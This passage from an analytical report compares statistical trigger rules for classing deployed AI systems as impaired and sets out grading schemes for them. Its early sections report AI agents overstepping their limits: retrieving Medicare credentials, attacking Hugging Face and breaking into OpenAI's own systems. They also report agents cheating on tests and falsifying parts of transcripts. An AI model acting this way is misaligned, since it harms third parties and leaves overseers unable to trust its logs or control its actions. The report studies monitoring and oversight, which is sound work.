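The email also understated what had happened. OpenAI said in it that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a later OpenAI statement that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files but had not accessed individual patient records. The error is a reason to let a first report start an investigation without treating its details as settled.

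OpenAI had at least two other opportunities to disclose the incident sooner or more clearly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports criticism that OpenAI did not raise the incident at the meeting. On 16 September, the company published a framework for reporting unwanted model behaviour, with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare access. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

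On 28 September, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged that the company should have handled its response better. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the September email, he said he didn't think so but would check. HotNews.ro, citing the Guardian, later reported that AI had drafted parts of the email and that people had reviewed and sent it.

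The known scope of the Australian incidents has also grown. OpenAI named four agencies in its September statement and by October had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, which follows the case. The government released the emails and messages on 23 November and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

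### One system or several

The comparison of the three rules combines incidents that involved different models. In the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, took part under reduced safeguards. A different internal model broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, using material that agents had left behind in earlier incidents. OpenAI has described the Medicare agent only as an experimental internal model.

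If each model counts as a separate system, the access on 18 June and the attack on 11 July may not be counted together. The rule requiring three related incidents might then never apply.

There is a good case for treating the incidents as related. The Hugging Face test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools. The Medicare agent was given an ordinary research question and was not told to attack anything, but it also responded to an obstacle by going beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

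This suggests a shared fault in how OpenAI trained persistent agents, but it doesn't prove that every OpenAI model has the fault to the same degree. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions it gives its commercial coding agents could reduce the tendency to attack outside the task's limits by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these results, but if they hold up, GPT-5.6 Sol could be impaired in a test environment with reduced safeguards and still be safe enough as a product.

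OpenAI also looked beyond the main model, much as American banks review a troubled borrower's other loans. It shut down the main model's family, stopped models derived from it and searched the records of earlier runs. It missed one version of the model, which it found and shut down on 29 July. A company that wants to restrict a whole family therefore needs an accurate list of the models in it.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the decision can be much easier before release. *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä*, a report by the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset, says the model acted on its own initiative in internal tests and did more than its instructions allowed. OpenAI could act on this evidence without waiting for harm or deciding which earlier incidents were related.

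### How clear the early warnings were

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is easier to see in hindsight.

The point about hindsight has some merit. AI models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI says all current frontier models do it in some form. Usually they find the answer on a public website. If each case counted as an incident, a rule triggered by one incident would class every frontier model as impaired. Security tests also make real incidents harder to spot, because staff expect agents in a hacking exercise to produce traffic that looks like an attack.

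That excuse is weaker for 27 June, because staff had traced that day's alert to agents using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Staff knew the activity was real, and its target was outside the exercise, but they advised against stopping the test. The May evidence is harder to judge because OpenAI gives few details of what the internal team saw or whom it told.

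Choosing between the rules on these facts would also require knowing how many similar alerts were not followed by a disaster. As with the watch-list figures for failed banks, the known warnings are only those that came before a disaster. Stopping a test after each alert would have disrupted little research if OpenAI had three such alerts a year, but if it had three a day, a rule based on one incident would have halted much of its research.

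OpenAI's claim about its improved monitoring has the same gap. The company says the new system, which reads the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But its engineers already knew what to look for when they made that estimate, and the company gives no false-alarm rate with the claim.

The records that an evidence-based trigger relies on may be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. The trigger is safer if it uses logs that agents cannot edit.

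### The thirty-minute limit

OpenAI has since adopted a rule with a much shorter time limit than any bank supervisor uses. Its most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it includes the default outcome that was missing at Silicon Valley Bank. It would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. The short limit is reasonable because pausing an internal test loses only some research time.

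The 30-minute limit applies only to the decision to stop. OpenAI plans to specify who may approve a restart, and it restores models case by case under tighter restrictions, but its August plan includes no fixed probation period. The tests it halted in early July resumed within two days, which a 30-minute limit alone would have allowed.

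## How long each rule takes to detect a problem

The OpenAI incidents show when each of three rules would have applied to one series of events. A company choosing a rule in advance has no such dates, but it can still compare rules by assuming how often faulty and sound systems produce incidents, then calculating how long each rule would take to trigger on average.

### One incident or three months in a row

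Suppose a fault causes incidents at random, at a constant average rate of r per day, and the company learns of each one immediately. Under a *first-incident rule*, the company classes the system as impaired after a single incident, so the average detection delay is 1/r days. If the fault causes one incident every 10 days on average, r is 0.1 and the average delay is 10 days.

A simple time-based trigger divides the calendar into windows of w days and requires at least one incident in each of m consecutive windows. The chance that a window contains an incident is

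p = 1 − e^(−rw)

where e is about 2.718. The average number of windows until the rule applies is

(1 − p^m) ÷ ((1 − p) × p^m)

The average number of windows the rule takes grows quickly as p, the chance that a window contains an incident, falls, because one window without an incident resets the count. Suppose the rule requires incidents in three consecutive 30-day windows. If incidents occur every 10 days on average, 95% of windows contain at least one, and the rule takes an average of 3.3 windows, or about 100 days, which is close to the minimum of 90. If incidents occur every 60 days on average, only 39% of windows contain one. It then takes an average of 2.5 windows to get the first window with an incident, 9 to get two in a row and 25.4, or about 762 days, to get three in a row.

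The formula counts whole windows. If the company acts on the first incident in the third window instead of waiting for the window to end, it saves about 22 days in the first case.

The slower rule protects sound systems. A sound system can also make an isolated error now and then, for example one every 100 days.

| | First-incident rule | Incident in each of three 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty system, one incident per 10 days | 10 days | 100 days |
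| Faulty system, one incident per 60 days | 60 days | 762 days |
| Sound system, one isolated error per 100 days | 100 days | 2,285 days |
| Chance of a false classification within 360 days | 97% | 13% |

Both rules eventually class the sound system as impaired, the first-incident rule after 100 days on average and the three-window rule after more than six years. But the three-window rule also lets the more frequent fault cause about ten incidents, and the rarer fault about thirteen, before the company has to act. That many incidents may be acceptable if each is a misspelt drug name, but not if each is an overdose.

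Because of their wording, two rules that most people would describe as "incidents for three months running" differ by a factor of almost fifteen in how long they take to class a sound system as impaired. The three-window rule allows up to 59 days between incidents, from the first day of one window to the last day of the next. The 90-day rule in the medicine example restarts after any gap of more than 30 days. Under the same assumptions, the 90-day rule takes about 132 days to detect the more frequent fault and about 92 years to class the sound system as impaired.

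### Adding up the evidence after each incident

A company can use the *sequential likelihood-ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to avoid both reacting to every sign of a problem and waiting three months. The test keeps a running total of the evidence and stops as soon as there is enough to decide whether the system is impaired.

The company first states two rates, such as 0.1 incidents per day for a faulty system and 0.01 for a sound one. After every incident it calculates how many times more probable its records are if the system is faulty than if it is sound. With n incidents in t days, this likelihood ratio is

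10^n × e^(−0.09t)

The 10 is the ratio of the two incident rates, and the 0.09 is the difference between them. Each incident multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10, and each day reduces it by about 9%, so about 26 days without an incident cancel the effect of one incident.

The company classes the system as impaired when the ratio reaches 100. If the system is sound, the chance of this happening is at most 1%, however long the test runs. This is because a sound system's ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, which keep his average at £1. If he had more than a 1% chance of reaching £100, he could stop whenever he got there and his average would exceed £1, which is impossible with fair bets. This result is called Ville's inequality.

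For the faulty system, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.09 = 0.140 per day. It has to reach ln 100 = 4.605, which takes about 4.605 ÷ 0.140 = 33 days. The true average is longer, about 39 days, because the ratio rises in jumps and usually passes 100 by some margin (the overshoot). The overshoot also lowers the chance of a false classification to about 0.5%.

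The company could replace the formula with a short list of deadlines. It would class the system as impaired if the third incident came within 25 days of the start, the fourth within 51 days, or the fifth within 76 days, and so on. This test detects a problem in less than half the time the three-window rule takes, with far fewer false classifications.

#### The test on the medicine log

The likelihood ratio for the five unsafe answers in the medicine example, counted from the faulty update on 1 March, develops as follows:

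| Unsafe answer | Days since the update | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 2 | 8.4 |
| 24 March | 23 | 12.6 |
| 15 April | 45 | 17.4 |
| 8 May | 68 | 22.0 |
| 30 May | 90 | 30.4 |

After three months, the ratio is still below 100. If the company had accepted a 5% chance of a false classification, the threshold would have been 20, and the ratio would have reached it on 8 May. The doctor and the engineers needed only one answer to settle the matter on 16 March, because they examined what the assistant had done. The test uses only the dates, so it works better as a backstop to investigating individual incidents than as a replacement for it.

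#### When the two rates are close

The test's reliability depends on the incident rates the company enters. A fault that causes one incident every 60 days has a rate much closer to a sound system's than the company assumed, and 60 days without an incident lower the ratio far more than one incident raises it. The test has only about a 3% chance of ever detecting this fault.

The company could design a second test to distinguish one incident per 60 days from one per 100 days. With the same 1% limit, that test would take about 2,493 days, or nearly seven years, before allowing for overshoot. The three-window rule detects the fault in 762 days, but only because it also classes a sound system as impaired after an average of 2,285 days. Counting incidents is not a quick and reliable way to detect a fault that barely changes how many occur.

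### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that incidents are unrelated and occur at a constant rate, that every incident is reported, and that the fault is present from the first day. Deployed AI systems are likely to violate each assumption.

#### Exposure changes

A sound system that makes one error per million conversations and handles 10,000 conversations a day makes an error every 100 days on average. If use triples, it makes one about every 33 days, although its error rate per conversation has not changed. The three-window rule would then wrongly class it as impaired after about 279 days instead of 2,285. Under the likelihood-ratio test, the chance of a false classification would rise from about 0.5% to about 31%.

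The remedy is to count conversations instead of days, much as tolerance-based monitoring tracks the share of affected users. The test compares a rate of one incident per 100,000 conversations with one per million, and its 1% limit on the risk of a false classification holds at any level of use. It needs an average of about 395,000 conversations to detect the faulty system, which takes 39 days at 10,000 conversations a day and 13 days at 30,000. A heavily used system can therefore have a faster rule without increasing that risk.

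#### People report only some incidents

If people report one incident in six, a fault that causes an incident every 10 days looks like one that causes an incident every 60. The average delay rises from 10 to 60 days under the first-incident rule, and from 100 to 762 under the three-window rule. The likelihood-ratio test would probably never trigger with its original assumed rates. A company that knew the reporting rate could fix this by dividing both rates by six, but the test would then take six times as long as with full reporting.

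Reporting rates also change. A news story about dangerous medical advice may prompt users to report answers they would have ignored a month earlier, which raises the count just as an increase in use would.

Driverless cars offer an unusual chance to check how completely voluntary and press-based records capture incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20.

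The researchers also used each source separately to sort months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the database covers newsworthy events inside and outside California, while the state also counts minor collisions. But a regulator with only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising.

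Incidents were reported after a mean delay of 170 days, though a few very late reports can raise a mean considerably. That delay is longer than the 90 days that separate the first-incident rule from the three-window rule in the ten-day case, so for a regulator who relies on press reports, faster reporting could matter more than the choice between those rules.

#### Incidents come in clusters

One error can produce several reports. If a user posts a dangerous answer online and two others try the same question that evening, the company may record three incidents in a day. The likelihood ratio then rises to almost 1,000, which is enough to class the system as impaired, even if it makes such an error only once every 100 days.

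The time-based trigger has an advantage when several reports have the same cause, because three reports in one window count the same as one. A company that uses the likelihood-ratio test would have to group such reports before counting them.

#### The fault begins later

The likelihood ratio keeps shrinking while a system works well, which delays detection if an update later breaks it. After 300 days of sound operation, the ratio has typically fallen to about one in 500 million, and evidence of the new fault must first reverse that fall. Before allowing for overshoot, detection then takes about 176 days instead of 33. The first-incident and three-window rules avoid this delay because neither counts past good performance in a system's favor.

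One solution is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). This detects faults that begin late much faster, but the 1% guarantee no longer holds. Each reset discards evidence of good performance, so the test will eventually class a sound system as impaired. The company can only choose a threshold that makes such errors rare.

The test could also restart with each new version. This suits faults caused by an update, but each restart adds another chance of a false classification. With 20 releases a year and a 1% limit on that chance for each release, the chance of at least one false classification in a year could reach 18%.

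### Harm per use as a classification

Mengesha and colleagues include the adjustment for exposure in a classification scheme. They estimate harm and exposure in two periods, usually consecutive years, and ask whether each use has become more or less harmful.

| | Exposure is growing | Exposure is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

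If the data are too poor to establish either trend, the case is "unclassifiable". To check how firm a result is, the researchers give each estimate a margin of error, draw thousands of possible values and count how often each class comes up.

The best data again come from driverless cars. American authorities recorded 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The researchers estimate a 91% probability that the trend is "mitigating".

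The distance for 2025 is extrapolated from Waymo's mileage and a guess at its share of all driverless miles. That guess is the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using only the 68% estimate would reduce the total to about 137 million miles and raise the rate to about 7.5 incidents per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

The evidence is weaker in their main case, which covers American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that were harmful therefore fell from 60% to 33%, and the researchers again class the trend as "mitigating", this time with a probability of 59%.

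That fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's published tests of its own models. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses. They took that share from OpenAI's tests and applied it to every other chatbot. If the tests were too lenient, or if other companies improved more slowly, harm per conversation may have fallen much less.

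Like the relative test in IFRS 9, the scheme measures only change, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot that responds badly in a third of conversations about suicide can be classed as "mitigating" and still be dangerous. Comparing two years is also too slow for a trigger rule and misses a problem that appears in March and disappears by September. The scheme is more useful for deciding which kinds of harm deserve closer monitoring.

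Even that much is often impossible. Three further cases could not be classified: AI-assisted cyberattacks against financial companies, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. One obstacle for the attacks and the scams is that nobody records how many attempts fail.

### Finding a harmed group from individual reports

A fault may affect only some users, as the confusion between pounds and kilograms does. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for such faults. The test looks for a group that files a larger share of the reports than expected from its share of users, so it does not require the total number of incidents.

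Suppose parents who give weights in pounds make up 20% of the medicine assistant's users. The researchers would choose a factor, for example 2, and test whether this group files more than 2 × 20% = 40% of the reports.

One version of the test works like the gambler's fair bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1. In a simplified form with a fixed bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.6, and every other report multiplies it by 0.6. If the group files 40% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If eight of the first ten reports come from the group, the stake grows to about 15.5. A tester who accepts a 10% chance of ever making a false accusation uses a threshold of 10, so this stake is enough to flag the group.

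The full method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. It can also test many overlapping groups at once, with a threshold that rises in proportion to the number of groups.

The factor allows for differences in how readily people report harm. If a group reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user and files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The tester has to assume the 1.25 because they can't work it out from the reports alone.

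#### The vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues tried the method on the known link between some COVID-19 vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. These vaccines raise the risk mainly in young men. The researchers took the 2021 reports of myocarditis in the American vaccine-safety database in the order they arrived. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The table gives the number of reports, counted across all groups, that the betting test needed.

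| Factor | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The test flagged young men first in every version. The later dates for boys are unsurprising, since American regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. A faster, approximate version of the test flagged young men on 22 February, after 34 reports, but its error guarantee strictly holds only for very long series.

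The original order of the reports could have sped up detection by chance, so the researchers reran the tests on 100 shuffled orders. The betting test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, the approximate test in all of them, and a more cautious third version in about 20.

These dates are probably earlier than officials could have achieved. The researchers knew which side effect to look for, although they point out that doctors' case studies in early 2021 might have drawn attention to it. They also had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying its age share by its sex share. For the lowest factor, they assume that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

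Caution about reporting habits can delay detection. In a second experiment, with simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait in one scenario from 638 reports to more than 16,000. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low factor and raising it later, which their method allows without weakening the guarantee.

For AI systems, the test would need complaints about one particular product and a reasonable idea of who uses it. Public catalogues of notable accidents provide neither, and Dai and colleagues exclude them. The test also cannot detect a fault that harms everyone equally, since each group's share of the reports would stay the same, so a company would also need to monitor the overall rate of harm.

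### The EU rule on trends in medical devices

Medical device makers in the EU already have a legal duty based on this kind of statistics. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires them to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks and the events have led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks to health or safety.

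Article 73 of the AI Act covers single serious incidents, whereas Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation covers events too minor to report one by one. If the medicine assistant were a medical device, a rise in wrong answers could trigger a report before any child went to hospital. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* describes a parallel rule for diagnostic tests, which covers "expected erroneous results". Both rules allow for occasional failures in a sound product and are triggered by a change in how often they occur.

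The manufacturer has to state in advance how often it expects such events, over what period it will count them and which statistical method it will use, so it cannot pick a convenient baseline after complaints arrive. It still chooses the baseline, however, and Article 88 sets no level of statistical significance.

Suppose a manufacturer expects nine minor incidents per quarter. It treats 15 or more as a significant increase because a sound device would produce that many less than 5% of the time. If the true rate doubles to 18, the first quarterly check has a 79% chance of detecting it. But if the manufacturer repeats the check every quarter for five years, a device that never changes has a 57% chance of reaching 15 at least once. Sequential tests prevent this build-up because they limit the chance of a false alarm across all the checks together.

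A false alarm does little harm at this stage, because a trend report does not change the device's status. The authority can make its own assessment and require the manufacturer to take measures. The regulation may change, because the Commission proposed amendments in December 2025 to simplify the rules for medical devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify a method. A rule like Article 88 would at least make providers write down their expected error rate before release. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how long a trigger rule will take to detect a problem or how often it will class a sound system as impaired.

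## Grading schemes proposed for AI systems

With only two classes, sound and impaired, a company has to either leave a doubtful system alone or take it out of use. Grades let it take milder measures when the evidence is weaker. Four proposals apply this idea to AI, but each grades something different. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) grades the ways a deployed system could cause harm. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) grades the coding tasks that AI agents do for banks and other regulated companies. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) grades the problems reported by monitoring software. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) grades systems by type of risk.

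| Proposal | What leads to stricter treatment | What leads to milder treatment | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | Serious possible harm with unproven safeguards, old evidence or slow detection | Current evidence and verified safeguards | One invented example |
| Kang | Any anomaly, security incident or wider use, at once | At least 20 clean deployments and approval by compliance staff | Calculations from assumed figures |
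| Boston and colleagues | A finding from a monitor with a higher severity level | No rule | 220 runs on invented documents |
| Mumtaz and colleagues | A riskier category of system | No rule | None |

### What moves a system up or down

Srivastava uses four monitoring tiers. If the possible harm is serious, the strictest tier applies whenever the safeguards are unproven, the evidence is out of date, or harm could occur before anyone notices the fault. Staff then check for warning signs daily, and approval to run the system lasts at most 90 days. Better evidence moves the system to the second tier, where approval can last 180 days. A system that could cause severe or irreversible harm can never go below the second tier.

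If nobody monitors part of a system, Srivastava counts the absence of reports from that part as "unresolved", not as evidence of safety. A system cannot have full approval while a question about serious harm is unresolved. Approval therefore lapses after 90 days unless somebody renews it on current evidence, whereas a bank loan is classed as sound until a payment is 90 days overdue.

Kang's three tiers depend on what the code does. If an agent changes a bank's rule for approving loans, a person must approve both the plan and the finished code. If it changes the bank's mobile app, a person must approve only the release. Changes to internal logging need no approval. An anomaly immediately moves a task to a stricter tier. Moving it back requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department.

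Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence on their own. An agent that breaks one deployment in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 without a failure. At 95% confidence, 20 successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so the other conditions matter a great deal.

Kang also claims that greater risk never leads to a milder tier and that uncertain cases go to the strictest one. The published algorithm doesn't quite do this, because it assigns customer-facing tasks to the middle tier before checking how certain the classification is. As a result, an uncertain customer-facing task may get the middle tier, while an equally uncertain internal task gets the strictest. Checking certainty first would fix this.

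Mumtaz and colleagues propose tiers based on a system's risks, not its behaviour. Systems with safety or discrimination risks need continuous monitoring and quarterly outside audits, while those with milder risks need an annual audit. A medical chatbot would stay in the top tier however many people it had harmed. The tiers therefore help decide how closely to monitor a system but do not specify when it has become impaired.

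### What the tests found

Only Boston and colleagues ran their scheme on working software. They adapted four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard of the US military:

- *Catastrophic* findings stop automated processing.
- *Critical* findings require a person to review the result before anyone relies on it.
- *Marginal* findings lead to occasional sampling.
- *Negligible* findings need no human attention.

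The researchers monitored an auditing agent with two known defects as it processed the invented accounts of 120 companies. In 100 of the 220 runs, the accounts contained one planted error. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,210 were marginal and 243 critical. People would have had to investigate only the critical findings, about 2% of the total. No findings were catastrophic or negligible, so half of the scale was untested.

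Of the 243 critical findings, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden files as missing documents, leaving 23. The researchers had also given each monitor a severity level in advance, so the result shows only that software can sort findings by those levels. It remains unknown whether the levels match the danger.

The planted errors made no difference to the agent's findings. It treated every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 findings per run whether or not the accounts were correct. One large fault can hide smaller ones, so engineers who repair it should retest the whole system.

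Srivastava gives the invented example of an agent that pays refunds. All 25 attempts to force a refund above the limit failed. Srivastava still counts the safeguard as unresolved, because 25 attempts without a breach are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7% for the safeguard, above the 10% maximum the company had set beforehand. With a new control in place, 60 attempts without a breach lower the upper bound to 6%. The example makes the rules easy to follow, but Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method on a real system.

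Kang estimates that the three tiers would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised AI coding. That range follows from assumptions about how many tasks fall into each tier and how much review slows them down. Kang has no data from a company that uses the scheme.

Mumtaz and colleagues started from 480 real cases in the AI Incident Database. They report that companies had at least partly met the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of incidents found by internal monitoring, compared with 5.3% of those found by outsiders. But they counted the method of detection as one of the signs that a company had met the requirement, so part of the gap results from how they measured compliance. The gap also provides little evidence about whether the proposed tiers would work.

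### Capability levels that a developer cannot rule out

OpenAI already grades its models before release. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. In biology, for example, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. In this approach, called *precautionary classification*, the developer applies the higher level because it cannot rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the approach in *Risky Business* as a model for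 other developers.

OpenAI did not take this precaution with every strong model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* called GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but below High. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* treated the next version as High in cybersecurity because OpenAI could no longer rule that level out. The card also says OpenAI was treating the model as High in biology "like other recent models", so the precaution had become routine within seven months of the first such decision.

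Astra is the clearest case of controls being tightened before a model was classified. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. OpenAI nevertheless paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, that the model met the Critical threshold.

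*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability tests give only a lower bound, because a model may be able to do more than testers got it to do. This is a good reason to act when in doubt, but the burden falls on legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

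#### A dangerous ability is not a fault

A capability level describes what a model could do if misused or unrestricted, while a finding of unsafe behaviour describes what a system did, or reliably does, when it should have done something else. For example, the medicine assistant was unsafe even though it could not hack anything, while Astra may be able to break into well-protected computers and still follow every instruction it gets.

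OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for new safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face and, "separately", the evidence about Astra, which took no part in that attack. The company still planned to release Astra at the Critical level, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved in tests.

A trigger rule for unsafe behaviour should require some sign of a fault. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, every system would be classed as impaired from its first day, because nobody can rule out every fault in a chatbot. The deadline after an alert should still depend on capability, with less time allowed for an agent that can break into hospital networks than for one that sorts photographs.

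Capability levels can also leave out behaviour entirely. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, which reviews the July 2025 launch, says it was unclear which capabilities would trigger OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models. Autonomy seemed the most relevant, but OpenAI did not appear to measure it. OpenAI has since promised to rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

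### An illustrative scheme with five grades

The table below is illustrative. No company or regulator uses it, and its numbers are proposed for debate. Grades 3 to 5 make up the impaired class.

| Grade | Evidence for entry | Time backstop | Consequences | Probation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound | The system has passed its tests, and no credible report of danger is open | Grade 2 after 180 days without fresh tests | Normal use and monitoring | None |
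| 2. Under watch | One credible report of a dangerous act or near miss | Grade 3 if the question is still open after 14 days | The company investigates, keeps all logs and searches old records | 30 days, or none if the company rules out the fault |
| 3. Partly impaired | An expert confirms the danger, and engineers reproduce the fault in one function | Grade 4 after 30 days without a repair that passes independent tests | That function is off until the repair passes, then in supervised use | 60 days of supervised use |
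| 4. Impaired | The fault affects the whole system or comes back after a repair | Grade 5 after 90 days without a repair that passes independent tests | The whole system is off until the repair passes, then in supervised use | 90 days of supervised use |
| 5. Withdrawn | A second repair fails, or the company has hidden evidence | None | The company takes the system off the market | No return, except as a new system with new approval |

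In *supervised use*, a qualified person checks each answer before anyone relies on it. This lets the system keep producing evidence, which it can't do while switched off. A system can fall several grades at once but rise only one at a time.

The 180-day limit in grade 1 follows Srivastava's idea that approval should expire. Caputo and colleagues similarly recommend classifying AI systems repeatedly, from before training until after release.

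#### The medicine assistant in the scheme

Suppose this scheme had applied to the medicine assistant from the earlier example, which read pounds as kilograms. The first two dates come from that example, and the rest are new.

| Date | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The company learns of the first dangerous answer | 2 |
| 16 March | A doctor confirms the danger, engineers reproduce the fault, and the company switches off dose calculations | 3 |
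| 27 March | The repair passes 2,995 independent test questions with weights in pounds, and supervised use begins | 3 |
| 20 April | A supervising pharmacist stops a wrong dose for a child whose weight the parent gave in stones, and engineers reproduce the error | 4 |
| 11 May | A new version, which makes parents confirm the weight in kilograms, passes its tests | 4 |
| 9 August | The 90-day probation period ends | 3 |
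| 8 October | The 60-day probation period ends | 2 |
| 7 November | The 30-day probation period ends | 1 |

Parents could still ask about side effects and storage between 16 March and 20 April, because only dose calculations were off or under supervision.

The number 2,995 comes from Srivastava's table of trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, 29 such trials show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%. These figures hold only if the test questions resemble real ones. In the example, the testers used pounds but some parents used stones, so the tests could not have found the second error no matter how many questions they included.

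An assistant could pass every question in a test sample and still do a lot of harm. If it answers 10,000 questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means ten dangerous answers daily. To show that fewer than one answer in 200,000 is dangerous, testers would need to ask about 600,000 questions and get no dangerous answers. Tests can confirm that a known fault has been repaired, but rare faults will show up only in use.

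The scheme is expensive for the company. The assistant takes 240 days to return to grade 1, and would have taken 105 without the second error. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per answer, checking 10,000 answers a day takes about 42 pharmacists working eight hours each. In grade 4, the company would probably have to turn most users away. Checking a random sample would be cheaper, but parents outside the sample would get unchecked answers before the repair had been shown to work.

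### Whether an update restarts the clock

An update should never restart the backstop, because otherwise a company could avoid a worse grade forever by releasing small changes. In the example, the assistant enters grade 4 on 20 April and needs a tested repair by 19 July, however many versions the company releases before then.

The probation period is harder. Evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one, which is a reason to start again. But a company that updates its product every two weeks would then never complete 60 days, and might put off useful security fixes. Srivastava proposes that the effect should depend on the size of the change and on how much the evidence depends on the part that changed:

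| Dependence of the evidence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
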